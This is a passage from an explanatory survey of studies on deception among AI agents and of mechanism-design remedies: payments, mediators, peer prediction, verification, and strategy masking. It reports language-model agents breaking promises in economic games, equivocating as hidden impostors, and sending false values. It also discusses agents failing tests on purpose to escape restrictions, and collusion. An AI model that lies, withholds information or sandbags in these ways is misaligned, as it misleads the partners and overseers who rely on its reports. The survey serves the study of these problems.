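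The Llama agents broke just as many promises, but in the opposite direction. They announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so each earned almost 3. In the one-shot version, the older Llama 3.3 also ordered the cheap dish whenever it was assigned to announce the expensive one. A high rate of broken promises is therefore weak evidence that the agents harm each other.

Llama's announcements in the bar game are even harder to explain as deception for gain. Nearly all its agents announced that they would go and then stayed home. In 1,000 decisions, only one agent ever went to the bar, so the others never used the room that their announcements could have made by keeping people away.

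### Plans, changes of mind and experience

In the diner's dilemma, nearly all of every model's broken promises were premeditated. In the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT's were. The GPT agents usually announced what they planned to do and then changed their minds, perhaps because another agent had said it would volunteer. Such an announcement isn't a misreport under the definition used here. The changes of mind still hurt the GPT agents, whose payoffs averaged −0.73 when one reliable volunteer would have given them an average of 0.8.

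The prompts may have increased the number of premeditated lies. The planning prompt asks the agent separately what it will do and what it will announce, and tells it that the plan is private. The final prompt repeats the plan, which may make the agent more likely to carry it out. Shi and colleagues used the same prompts in every condition, so the results can't show how often the models would have thought of lying without these questions. They also point out that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

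Experience made some agents more honest without making them more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. Their average payoff was 2.00 throughout, so they were still ordering the expensive dish, but they now usually announced it truthfully. Their trust ratings rose from 1.0 to 2.9.

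In the public goods game, GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all their promises in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. The payoffs show that by the last round GPT agents contributed almost nothing, and mostly said so, while Claude agents had gone from contributing nothing to contributing about two of their five tokens. Both models' agents became more accurate as they saw each other's actions, which fits the earlier analysis of repeated dealings with certain detection. But Llama agents also saw each other's actions, and they still broke between 83% and 91% of their promises in every one of the ten rounds.

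In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT's rate rose instead, from 10% to about a third. Its average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last.

### When different models play together

A false promise is more likely to benefit the agent that makes it when the partner tends to believe it. Shi and colleagues therefore also mixed models within a group. Payoffs differed most between partners in the diner's dilemma and the bar game, and Shi and colleagues base their main conclusion on the diner's dilemma. The table shows average payoffs in that game when one agent ran on a different model from the other four and made its announcement first.

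| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to how the models interpret announcements. They think Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. Llama then orders a cheap dish because the others have said they will, and pays part of the bill for the expensive dishes they actually order. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others.

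The rates of broken promises don't fit this explanation well, because Llama fell furthest behind the partners that broke the smallest share of their promises. When Llama played with four GPT agents, they broke 79% of their promises and earned 1.55 more than it did. When it played with four Claude agents, they broke 14% and earned 2.60 more. The payoffs in that group suggest that the Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish, and their low rate of broken promises means that they usually said they would. Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds.

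Llama also ordered the cheap dish when it played only with other Llama agents, which announced that they would order the expensive one. So it may tend to order the cheap dish whatever the other agents announce. Its partners would then gain by ordering the expensive dish, whether or not they lied about it. Running the game without messages would show how much the promises contributed, but all 126 conditions included messages.

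The number of Llama agents in the group also mattered. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents earned. This contradicts the general claim that GPT exploits Llama, but it supports Shi and colleagues' advice to test the actual combination of models before deploying it.

### When messages steady play

Messages can also change what agents do without giving any of them an advantage. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* compares how four small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) play with and without messages. Two agents choose A or B in each of ten rounds. In half the conditions, each agent first sends the other a non-binding, one-sentence message.

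The four games use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents earn 3 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. If their choices differ, the one that chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0, so B always gives the higher payoff in a single round. In Harmony, both earn 5 if both choose A, and A is always the better choice. Snowdrift and Stag Hunt lie between these two. The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business deal or a social situation, and ran 100 pairs in every condition, or 19,200 pairs in all.

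The agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, both agents also chose A more often, and the average payoff rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 per round, depending on the game. Messages therefore helped on average, even where the theory gives little reason to believe them. They reduced switching by 46 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents' interests conflict, and by 44 points in Harmony, where their interests coincide.

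Part of the improvement came from messages reducing needless switching. Without messages, 92% of the Qwen agents and 83% of the Granite agents switched in every round, even in Harmony, where switching makes no sense. Gemma and Falcon switched less to begin with, and messages reduced switching by only 14 points for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

The researchers also replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's message with unrelated text. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 13 points, and the unrelated text reduced it by 7. For Falcon, the unrelated text had as large an effect as the real message. Some of the effect therefore came from extra text in the prompt rather than from learning what the partner intended.

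This is the only one of the four studies that varied the wording while keeping the payoffs fixed, and the wording affected the results. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. They significantly increased it in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation. The main results don't measure whether the messages were true, so they can't show whether an agent gained by promising A and choosing B.

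### Hidden roles and vague answers

An agent with a secret role can lie about that role as well as about its plans. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies this in a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out all the impostors. The impostors secretly kill crewmates and win when there are as many impostors as crewmates left. After someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

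All the players ran on Llama 3.2. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, 100 for each of eleven combinations of crewmates and impostors. They used another model, Gemini, to sort the deceptive statements into falsification (misreporting), concealment (withholding) and equivocation (vague language that misleads but is technically true).

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the statements coded as deceptive, falsification 2.2%, and concealment 0.7%. Gemini couldn't classify the rest. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalizes outright falsehoods but leaves vague answers as a safe alternative. They didn't compare the model with one that lacked this training, so their results don't test the explanation.

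The share of equivocation may also be too high. Milkowski and Weninger list the three kinds of deception and a label for missing or unreadable text, but no label for honest speech, so an innocent but vague remark might have counted as equivocation. Equivocation was the most common label even for crewmates, who had no secret role to hide. In a separate classification of the same dialogue, 98% of statements were suggestions or requests, such as a proposal to check a certain room. A suggestion can mislead, but is hard to call true or false.

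Impostors made statements of fact more often than crewmates, although both did so rarely (1.7% against 0.5%). This difference shows that the role had some effect, but the role combines a hidden fact, opposed payoffs and an instruction to avoid detection, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

The impostors won more often than the crew, but neither the amount nor the kind of deception predicted who won. Deceptive statements were more common in games with more ejections, and Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings and so more talk of every kind, which may be a simpler explanation.

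The drone that relayed a map behaved very differently, since 56% of the values it sent were false. The type of message may explain part of this difference. An impostor asked where it was can answer vaguely, but the drone had to send a number for each cell. Requiring precise answers leaves less room to equivocate and makes lies easier to count, but it may also lead a model to lie when it would otherwise have been vague.

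### Gaining from information without lying

An agent can also gain from knowing something the other side doesn't, without saying anything false. Huang and colleagues, who ran the drone experiment, also tested a supplier and a buyer bargaining over a price. The surplus is the difference between the least the supplier would accept and the most the buyer would pay. The supplier's share of it peaked at 0.56 and 0.68, both when the supplier knew the buyer's limit.

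Suppose the supplier needs at least 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100. An equal split of the surplus gives a price of 80, while a supplier's share of 0.56 gives 82.4 and a share of 0.68 gives 87.2. A supplier that knows the buyer's limit can refuse lower offers without exaggerating its costs, so its share of the surplus can't show whether it exaggerated them. To find a lie, Huang and colleagues would have to compare the supplier's statements with what it knew.

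In one intermediate condition, the two sides almost never agreed. If this result is reliable, both sides lost the surplus they could have shared, as the two robots did when each insisted on its own gate. But Huang and colleagues ran only a few negotiations per condition, so chance could explain much of the difference between conditions.

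## Ways to make truthful messages pay

To remove the gain from lying, a designer can try to make the sender and receiver want the same response to a message, penalize false reports, give the receiver another way to learn the truth, or prevent the sender from choosing its message after seeing the facts.

### Payments between agents

The most direct remedy is to give the agents a shared reward, but this makes it harder for each agent to learn what its own actions achieve, and the owners of different agents will rarely agree to pool their rewards. A payment can instead remove the incentive for a particular misreport without otherwise changing the agents' individual rewards.

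In the two-job example, an able robot expected 3.2 from telling the truth and 4.0 from claiming it couldn't do the hard job. Suppose the robot with the easy job pays *t* to its partner once the partner finishes the hard one. If both robots say they are able, the coin toss makes each equally likely to pay or receive *t*, so the payment doesn't change their average reward. If the partner is unable, the truthful robot receives *t*, so telling the truth earns 3.2 + 0.2*t* on average. Lying earns 0.8 × (5 − *t*) = 4 − 0.8*t*. The two are equal at *t* = 0.8, and any larger payment makes telling the truth better. The pair then abandons 4% of sites instead of 18%, and both able and unable robots expect about 3.36 instead of 2.86.

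To calculate the payment of 0.8, the designer has to know that 80% of robots are able. A payment of 1.5 works without this knowledge because it makes both jobs worth 3.5. A robot that hides its ability then gains nothing if its partner is able and loses 3.5 if its partner is not.

Economists call the general method a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each agent *j* reports the value *v*ⱼ(*x*) that it places on every possible outcome *x*, and a planner picks the outcome *k* with the highest total. In Clarke's version, agent *i* then pays

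maxₓ Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*k*),

where both sums leave out agent *i*. This is the amount by which agent *i*'s report has made the others worse off. After paying it, agent *i* is left with the total value of outcome *k* to everyone, minus a term that its own report cannot change. The payment therefore gives it the incentives of a shared reward.

The example of the two robots that had to agree on a gate shows how this works. Each robot earns 1 at its favourite gate. At the other gate, a flexible robot earns 0.9 and a stubborn one earns 0.5. When a stubborn robot meets a flexible one, the planner sends both to the stubborn robot's gate, and the stubborn robot pays the 0.1 that its partner loses. If a flexible robot posed as stubborn to a flexible partner, it would get its own gate but pay 0.1, leaving it with the same 0.9 it earns at the other gate. With a stubborn partner, it would sometimes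 get its own gate, but it would then pay 0.5. Reporting truthfully is therefore best whatever the share of flexible robots, which was not true without payments.

The drawback is that the money has to leave the pair, because returning it could restore the incentive to lie. When 30% of robots are flexible, each robot earns 0.85 on average and pays 0.15. That leaves it with 0.70, less than the 0.81 it would get from a fair coin. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) notes that such mechanisms do not in general balance their budgets, although Clarke's version never needs a subsidy. The problem disappears if the payments are only numbers in a training run. One model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that a designer can raise an AI agent's rewards without limit and at no cost.

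### The revelation principle

The revelation principle shows that no set of rules, including one that lets agents bluff, can do better than asking for the truth. Suppose some rules have an equilibrium in which agents bluff or stay silent. The designer can replace them with a program that asks each agent for its type and then plays the strategy that an agent of that type would have used. Lying would only make the program play another type's strategy. The agent could have played that strategy under the old rules and had no reason to, so it has no reason to lie to the program.

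The principle can make every report honest without improving the outcome. In one equilibrium of the two-job example, able robots admitted their ability 71% of the time. A program could accept honest reports from all of them and treat 29% of the able ones as unable, and the robots would still abandon 18% of sites. The program must also keep to its rule, because the robots would go back to lying if it started giving the hard job to every robot that admitted it was able. Pram and Schipper point out that the principle may fail when the designer cannot commit to the rules.

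Bergemann and colleagues prove a version for AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know, and which act for themselves after reporting. The rules must make these agents obedient as well as honest. An agent that would gain nothing from a false report alone might gain by misreporting its type and then ignoring the instruction it receives, so the rules must also deter agents from doing both.

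### A limit on voluntary trade

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on what payments can achieve in a simple trade. Suppose one robot holds a charging slot that another may want, and each knows only what the slot is worth to itself. A designer wants rules under which the slot changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, both robots take part willingly, truthful reports are an equilibrium, and no outsider adds money. If the two values are independent and either could be higher, no set of rules meets all four conditions.

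Suppose each robot's value for the slot is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under Clarke's payments, the seller would receive nothing for the slot, so it would not willingly take part. Another Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges the buyer the seller's value and gives the seller the buyer's value whenever they trade, so neither can improve its price by misreporting. If the slot is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.7, and someone else has to supply the difference of 0.3. On average the subsidy is 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best possible rules let the robots trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They then trade 28% of the time instead of 50%, and capture 84% of the possible gain. Someone who owns both robots can avoid this limit by ordering them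 to take part, but separate owners usually cannot.

### A mediator that keeps reports private

A mediator can sometimes help when agents can't pay each other. Banks and Calvert showed that in coordination problems like the one with the two gates, direct talk cannot always achieve the best result the agents' incentives allow. They worked out when the agents need a mediator, and studied whether the communication has to be private and whether anyone has to enforce the mediator's advice.

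The robots at the gates can do better with a mediator. When they spoke to each other directly, the risk of a missed meeting kept flexible robots honest, but that risk was far larger than necessary. Suppose instead that each robot reports its type to a mediator, which privately tells it where to go. The mediator sends mixed pairs to the stubborn robot's gate and matching pairs to a gate chosen by coin toss, except that it deliberately separates 8% of stubborn pairs. With 30% of robots flexible, a flexible robot earns 0.915 by telling the truth and 0.912 by posing as stubborn. The average over all robots is 0.82, compared with 0.60 for truthful reports without a mediator and 0.81 for a fair coin.

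Nobody has to enforce these instructions, because each robot expects its partner to be at the gate the mediator named. However, the robots must be unable to compare instructions. If two stubborn robots knew that the mediator had separated them, one would change gates so that they met, and flexible robots could then pose as stubborn without risk. The robots must also trust the mediator to separate them only as often as it promised.

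### Agents that have not thought of everything

In all these mechanisms, agents report values for outcomes that somebody has listed, so the mechanisms miss any possibility that one agent has thought of but keeps to itself. Pram and Schipper give the example of a contractor who knows that digging near a railway station may uncover an unexploded bomb. Telling a buyer that this "may or may not" happen gives no information, because it rules nothing out, but it can make the buyer think of the possibility.

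In this mechanism, agents first report their values as they see them. A mediator then tells everyone about every possibility raised in any report, and the agents revise their reports. This repeats until nobody has anything to add. Payments follow the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, with one extra term. If a single agent brought the group to its final level of awareness, the other agents pay it a reward that reflects how much the new possibilities could matter, so the extra term needs no outside money. The method works because an agent can hide a possibility it has thought of but can't report one it hasn't.

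The guarantee that agents gain by taking part covers only the outcomes they foresaw. An agent may join willingly and later owe money for another agent's discovery. Pram and Schipper add that an agent might therefore refuse to join if it suspects it is missing something.

### Scoring reports against each other

A fine for lying requires someone to find out the truth. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead compares one agent's report with another's. Suppose two scouts inspect the same tunnel with separate instruments that are right 80% of the time, and rich and poor tunnels are equally common. If one scout's instrument reads "rich", the other's does too with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The scorer therefore treats a scout's report of "rich" as a forecast that the other scout will report "rich" with probability 0.68, and pays the first scout the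 logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the other's actual report.

If the other scout is honest, a true report scores an average of 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.63, while a false one scores −0.90. If a lie would gain the scout one unit elsewhere, multiplying the scores by four is enough to deter it, without anyone having to look inside the tunnel.

But honesty is only one of the equilibria. If both scouts say "rich" every day without looking, each earns ln 0.68 = −0.39, more than honest scouts earn, and neither can gain by changing its report alone. With many tunnels, the scorer can reward agreement about the same tunnel and deduct for agreement about different ones. Honest scouts agree 68% of the time on the same tunnel and 50% on different ones, a difference of 18 points, whereas scouts that always say "rich" score zero because they agree every time in both cases.

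Ohsawa (2023), in *Truthful Self-Play*, adapted peer prediction to reinforcement learning. The scorer uses the other agents' actions as its evidence, since it can see those but not what the agents privately know. If agent *i* sends message *z*ᵢ and agent *j* takes action *a*ⱼ, the score is log *π*(*a*ⱼ | *z*ᵢ), the logarithm of the probability that the agents' common policy gives to that action after that message. Training then subtracts the average over all *n* agents:

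*y*ᵢⱼ = log *π*(*a*ⱼ | *z*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σₖ log *π*(*a*ⱼ | *z*ₖ),

where an agent's score for predicting its own action counts as zero. The adjusted scores add up to zero, so they shift reward between agents without changing the total. Training adds them to each agent's individual reward with a weight *β*. Ohsawa's theorem states that the agents reach the best joint outcome if *β* is larger than the rate at which misreporting can trade a worse score for more ordinary reward. The weight thus has the same job as a fine that must exceed the gain from lying.

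Ohsawa tested the method on IC3Net, the system whose agents can close a gate to withhold information. The table gives the average cost to the group (lower is better) and its standard deviation over three training runs.

| Task | Ordinary training | With peer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three predators | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| Five predators | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 |
| Junction, 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 |
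| Junction, 10 cars | 17.54 ± 6.44 | 12.83 ± 2.50 |
| Junction, 20 cars | 216.3 ± 131.7 | 132.6 ± 17.9 |
| StarCraft, search | 2.28 ± 1.43 | 1.36 ± 0.11 |
| StarCraft, combat | 3.82 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 1.55 |

Peer scores helped in every task, but with three runs each, several of the differences could be due to chance. The scores also reward messages that predict what others do, so some of the benefit may come from more useful messages rather than fewer lies.

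The theorem doesn't remove the problem of uninformative equilibria. Its proof requires a true message to score better than any other. If the common policy ignores messages, *π*(*a*ⱼ | *z*ᵢ) is the same for every message, so a true message scores no better than noise and the agents have no reason to stop babbling.

Ohsawa also describes a small game in which ordinary training teaches an agent to lie. Two agents guess how a coin landed, and each has an independent chance of having seen it. If both are right, each earns *c*, which is less than 1. If only one is right, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. An agent that has seen the coin does best to mislead a partner that hasn't. Ohsawa calls constant lying an equilibrium, but this assumes that the partner keeps believing the messages. A partner that expected a lie would guess the opposite of the message, as the hauler did when it expected a swapped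 map. Once both agents allow for this, the only equilibrium left is babbling.

Bergemann and colleagues go further than Ohsawa in theory. In their model, agents report on one another's preferences and abilities, and the designer scores those reports. If agents of different types hold different beliefs about the others, and rewards are free and unlimited, the designer can bring about any outcome. They present this as a benchmark, since the payments depend on fine details of each agent's beliefs about the others.

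### Letting the receiver check

A sender that can prove what it says may reveal its information voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in 1981. Suppose the prospector always wants more trucks and has a certified survey that it can show or withhold. If the dispatcher took silence to mean an average site, every prospector with a better site would show its survey. Silence would then mean a site from the lower half, where the average is 0.25, so every prospector with a site above 0.25 would show its survey too. The same reasoning repeats until every prospector except one with the worst possible site shows its survey.

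Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the argument weakens if the prospector may not have a survey. If it lacks one with probability *q*, prospectors whose sites need less than √*q*/(1 + √*q*) of the fleet can pass for those without surveys. The worst third of sites stays hidden when a quarter of prospectors have no survey, and the worst 9% stays hidden even when only 1% have none.

Agents can also prove ability more reliably than inability. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, agents can hide abilities but can't fake them. If the more capable AI agents are also the less biased ones, the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's type. It gives more freedom to agents that pass harder tests, which biased agents can't pass. If the more capable agents are instead the more biased ones, they would fail on purpose to escape restrictions. The designer then learns nothing useful from the tests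 and does best to give all agents the same set of permitted actions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the analysis to long relationships, where an agent's future permissions can reward its present honesty.

In practice, checking costs money and covers only some claims. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested language models in MixTalk, a game with both limits. A sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car that has 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver can check half of the attributes, but it can make only a few checks, and each one lowers its reward. It then estimates all the attributes. The sender gains if the receiver overestimates some of them, but it loses some reward for each claim it makes and is penalized if a check proves one false. Each pair of models played 90 games with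 12 attributes and 90 with 24.

The table shows results for the smaller games. The columns for omissions and false claims weight each attribute by its importance to the sender. For false claims, they also count how far the claim was from the truth.

| Model | Left out | False, checkable | False, not checkable | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
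| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Lying about checkable facts seems to have gained the models little. GPT-5-mini rarely did it and earned as much as Grok, which did it often. GPT-4.1-mini never lied and earned only slightly less. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, and vice versa. That fits Kimi and Gemini, but GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

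The receivers were less suspicious of silence than Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires. In the larger games, senders left out attributes that made up at least half of the total importance. As receivers, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini assumed that these attributes were about average, which gives a sender reason to leave out any that are below average. Their assumption may be partly justified, because a sender might also stay silent to avoid the cost of making a claim.

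Mahmud and colleagues also replayed the game between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. With no checks and free claims, Grok lied much more and GPT-5-mini's estimates got worse. When GPT-5-mini automatically saw the true value of everything Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped lying but left out the unfavourable facts. GPT-5-mini's estimates were still the most accurate under these rules. These results come from only one pair of models. The first set of rules also removed the checks and made claims free at the same time, so both changes may have contributed to the increase in lying.

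Receivers can also learn to check messages more selectively. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok statistics on how often the most successful receivers had checked each attribute, along with a spending limit. In the larger games, its average payoff as a receiver rose by 6.5%, mainly because it paid for fewer checks. The senders' messages stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether senders that noticed the new pattern would have lied about the attributes Grok had stopped checking.

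### Binding the sender to a rule

A sender may gain from giving up the freedom to lie. The prospector, for example, would have gained if it could have bound itself to tell the truth. The sender announces a reporting rule before it sees the facts and cannot depart from it afterwards. Economists call the design of such rules information design.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard example in which a professor recommends students to a company. One third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student, loses 1 from hiring a weak one, and gets 0 if it doesn't hire. The professor gains 1 from every hire. With cheap talk, the professor would recommend everyone, so the company would ignore the recommendations and hire nobody.

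Suppose the professor commits to recommending every strong student and a share *x* of the weak ones. The company follows the recommendations if they don't lower its expected reward:

1/3 − (2/3)*x* ≥ 0.

The professor can therefore recommend half of the weak students. Lin and colleagues call such a condition an obedience constraint. The table shows the average reward per student in the three cases.

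| Reporting rule | Professor | Company |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment, letters ignored | 0 | 0 |
| Only strong students recommended | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Half of the weak students recommended too | 2/3 | 0 |

Commitment makes the letters informative, but the professor gets all of the benefit. The company isn't deceived, because it knows that half of the recommended students are weak. But it earns no more than it would without reading the letters.

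In the experiments, an ordinary learning algorithm led to the company ignoring the professor's letters. With the obedience constraint added to its training, the professor learned the rule that was best for itself. An older method, which trains the sender to help the receiver evaluate its situation, produced honest letters. Requiring the letters to benefit the company made the professor more honest, and a stricter requirement had a larger effect.

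The constraint worked because the researchers controlled the professor's training and let it use the company's policy. They note that, without a reputation system, a sender could announce an acceptable rule and then follow a different one. If the owner of a trained network can't alter it, the network is in effect committed to one rule, but the receiver still needs a way to know which rule that is.

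### Asking senders with opposite biases

A receiver that can consult several informed senders doesn't depend on any one of them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model's objective includes the patient's recovery but also favours its sponsor's drugs. This favouritism cancels out when averaged over all the models.

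The formal condition is that some weighted average of the senders' rewards *U*ᵢ comes within *ε* of the receiver's reward *u*, apart from a constant *c*:

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε* for every action *a* and state *y*.

The weights *w*ᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. All the senders have the same information, and each commits to a way of answering before the conversation starts. Collina and colleagues prove that if a sender with the receiver's goals could lead the receiver to its best action, then in every equilibrium among the biased senders the receiver does at most 2*ε* worse than it would with that sender.

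In the proof, any one sender could switch to revealing everything useful, and the receiver would then take its best action. No sender gains by switching in equilibrium, so each sender's reward is at least as high as it would be if the receiver were fully informed. The same holds for the weighted average of the senders' rewards. Since that average is nearly the receiver's own reward, the receiver must do nearly as well as if it were fully informed.

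The recommendation letters illustrate this competition. Suppose professor A now earns the company's reward plus 2 for each hire, and professor B earns the company's reward minus 2 for each hire. Their average is exactly the company's reward. If both said nothing, the company would hire nobody, and A could gain 1 per student on average by revealing who is strong. If A also recommended half of the weak students, B would lose 4/3 per student, but could reduce this loss to 1/3 by revealing which students are weak. Hiring exactly the strong students is the only outcome in which neither professor wants to change anything.

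The theorem also requires the professors to care about the students' quality. If A wanted only hires and B wanted only rejections, no average of their rewards would depend on which students were strong. Nor would the theorem apply if all the senders were biased in the same direction, as models from one developer might be.

Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition is met. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then created up to 100 variants of the model by rewording its prompt. A weighted average of the variants matched the original judgments much better than any single variant did. They found the same with film ratings and opinion polls. In simulations, users who picked the best of several biased models did at least as well as the theory predicts. These tests support the assumption about averages, but they don't show that deployed models compete in this way.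 The theorem also assumes senders act independently, so it doesn't cover senders that agree on a common story. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail.

### Taking lies out of the learned objective

A designer who controls the sender can make lying unattractive without involving the receiver. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, did this with agents that play the card game Coup. Each player has hidden cards that entitle it to certain actions, such as taking coins, but it may claim a card that it doesn't hold. If an opponent challenges the claim, the player loses a card if the claim is false, and the challenger loses one if it is true.

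An ordinary learning agent estimates one value for each action. Keane and colleagues' agent estimates four, for winning, successful challenges, successful lies, and luring opponents into mistaken challenges. It picks the action with the highest weighted sum

Σₖ *m*ₖ*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*),

where *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) is the estimate of kind *k* for action *a* in situation *s*, and the weights *m*ₖ form the mask. They trained an agent with weight 1 on winning and 0 on everything else. It still estimated what lies would bring, although these estimates didn't affect its choices. After training, they could discourage lying by giving the estimate a negative weight, without training the agent again.

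Keane and colleagues tried weights from −5 to 5, with 5,000 games for each. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often than before. With negative weights, it almost never lied, and its win rate hardly changed. They suggest that lying helps in only a few situations in Coup, so an agent loses little by avoiding it.

Part of this result may be due to the opponents' failure to adapt. They kept challenging an agent that no longer lied, and they lost a card for each mistaken challenge. Keane and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test against harder opponents, but those opponents did not adapt either. Opponents that noticed the agent's honesty would stop challenging it, and the agent might then win less often.

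The method also requires someone to label lies during training, which is easy in Coup because the simulator records every card. Designers can often do the same for other agents by training them in a simulation that records the truth but hides it from the agents' partners. Vague answers from a language model are harder to label, and a mask that covers only false claims still lets the agent withhold information. An owner whose agent profits from lying also has little reason to apply the mask.
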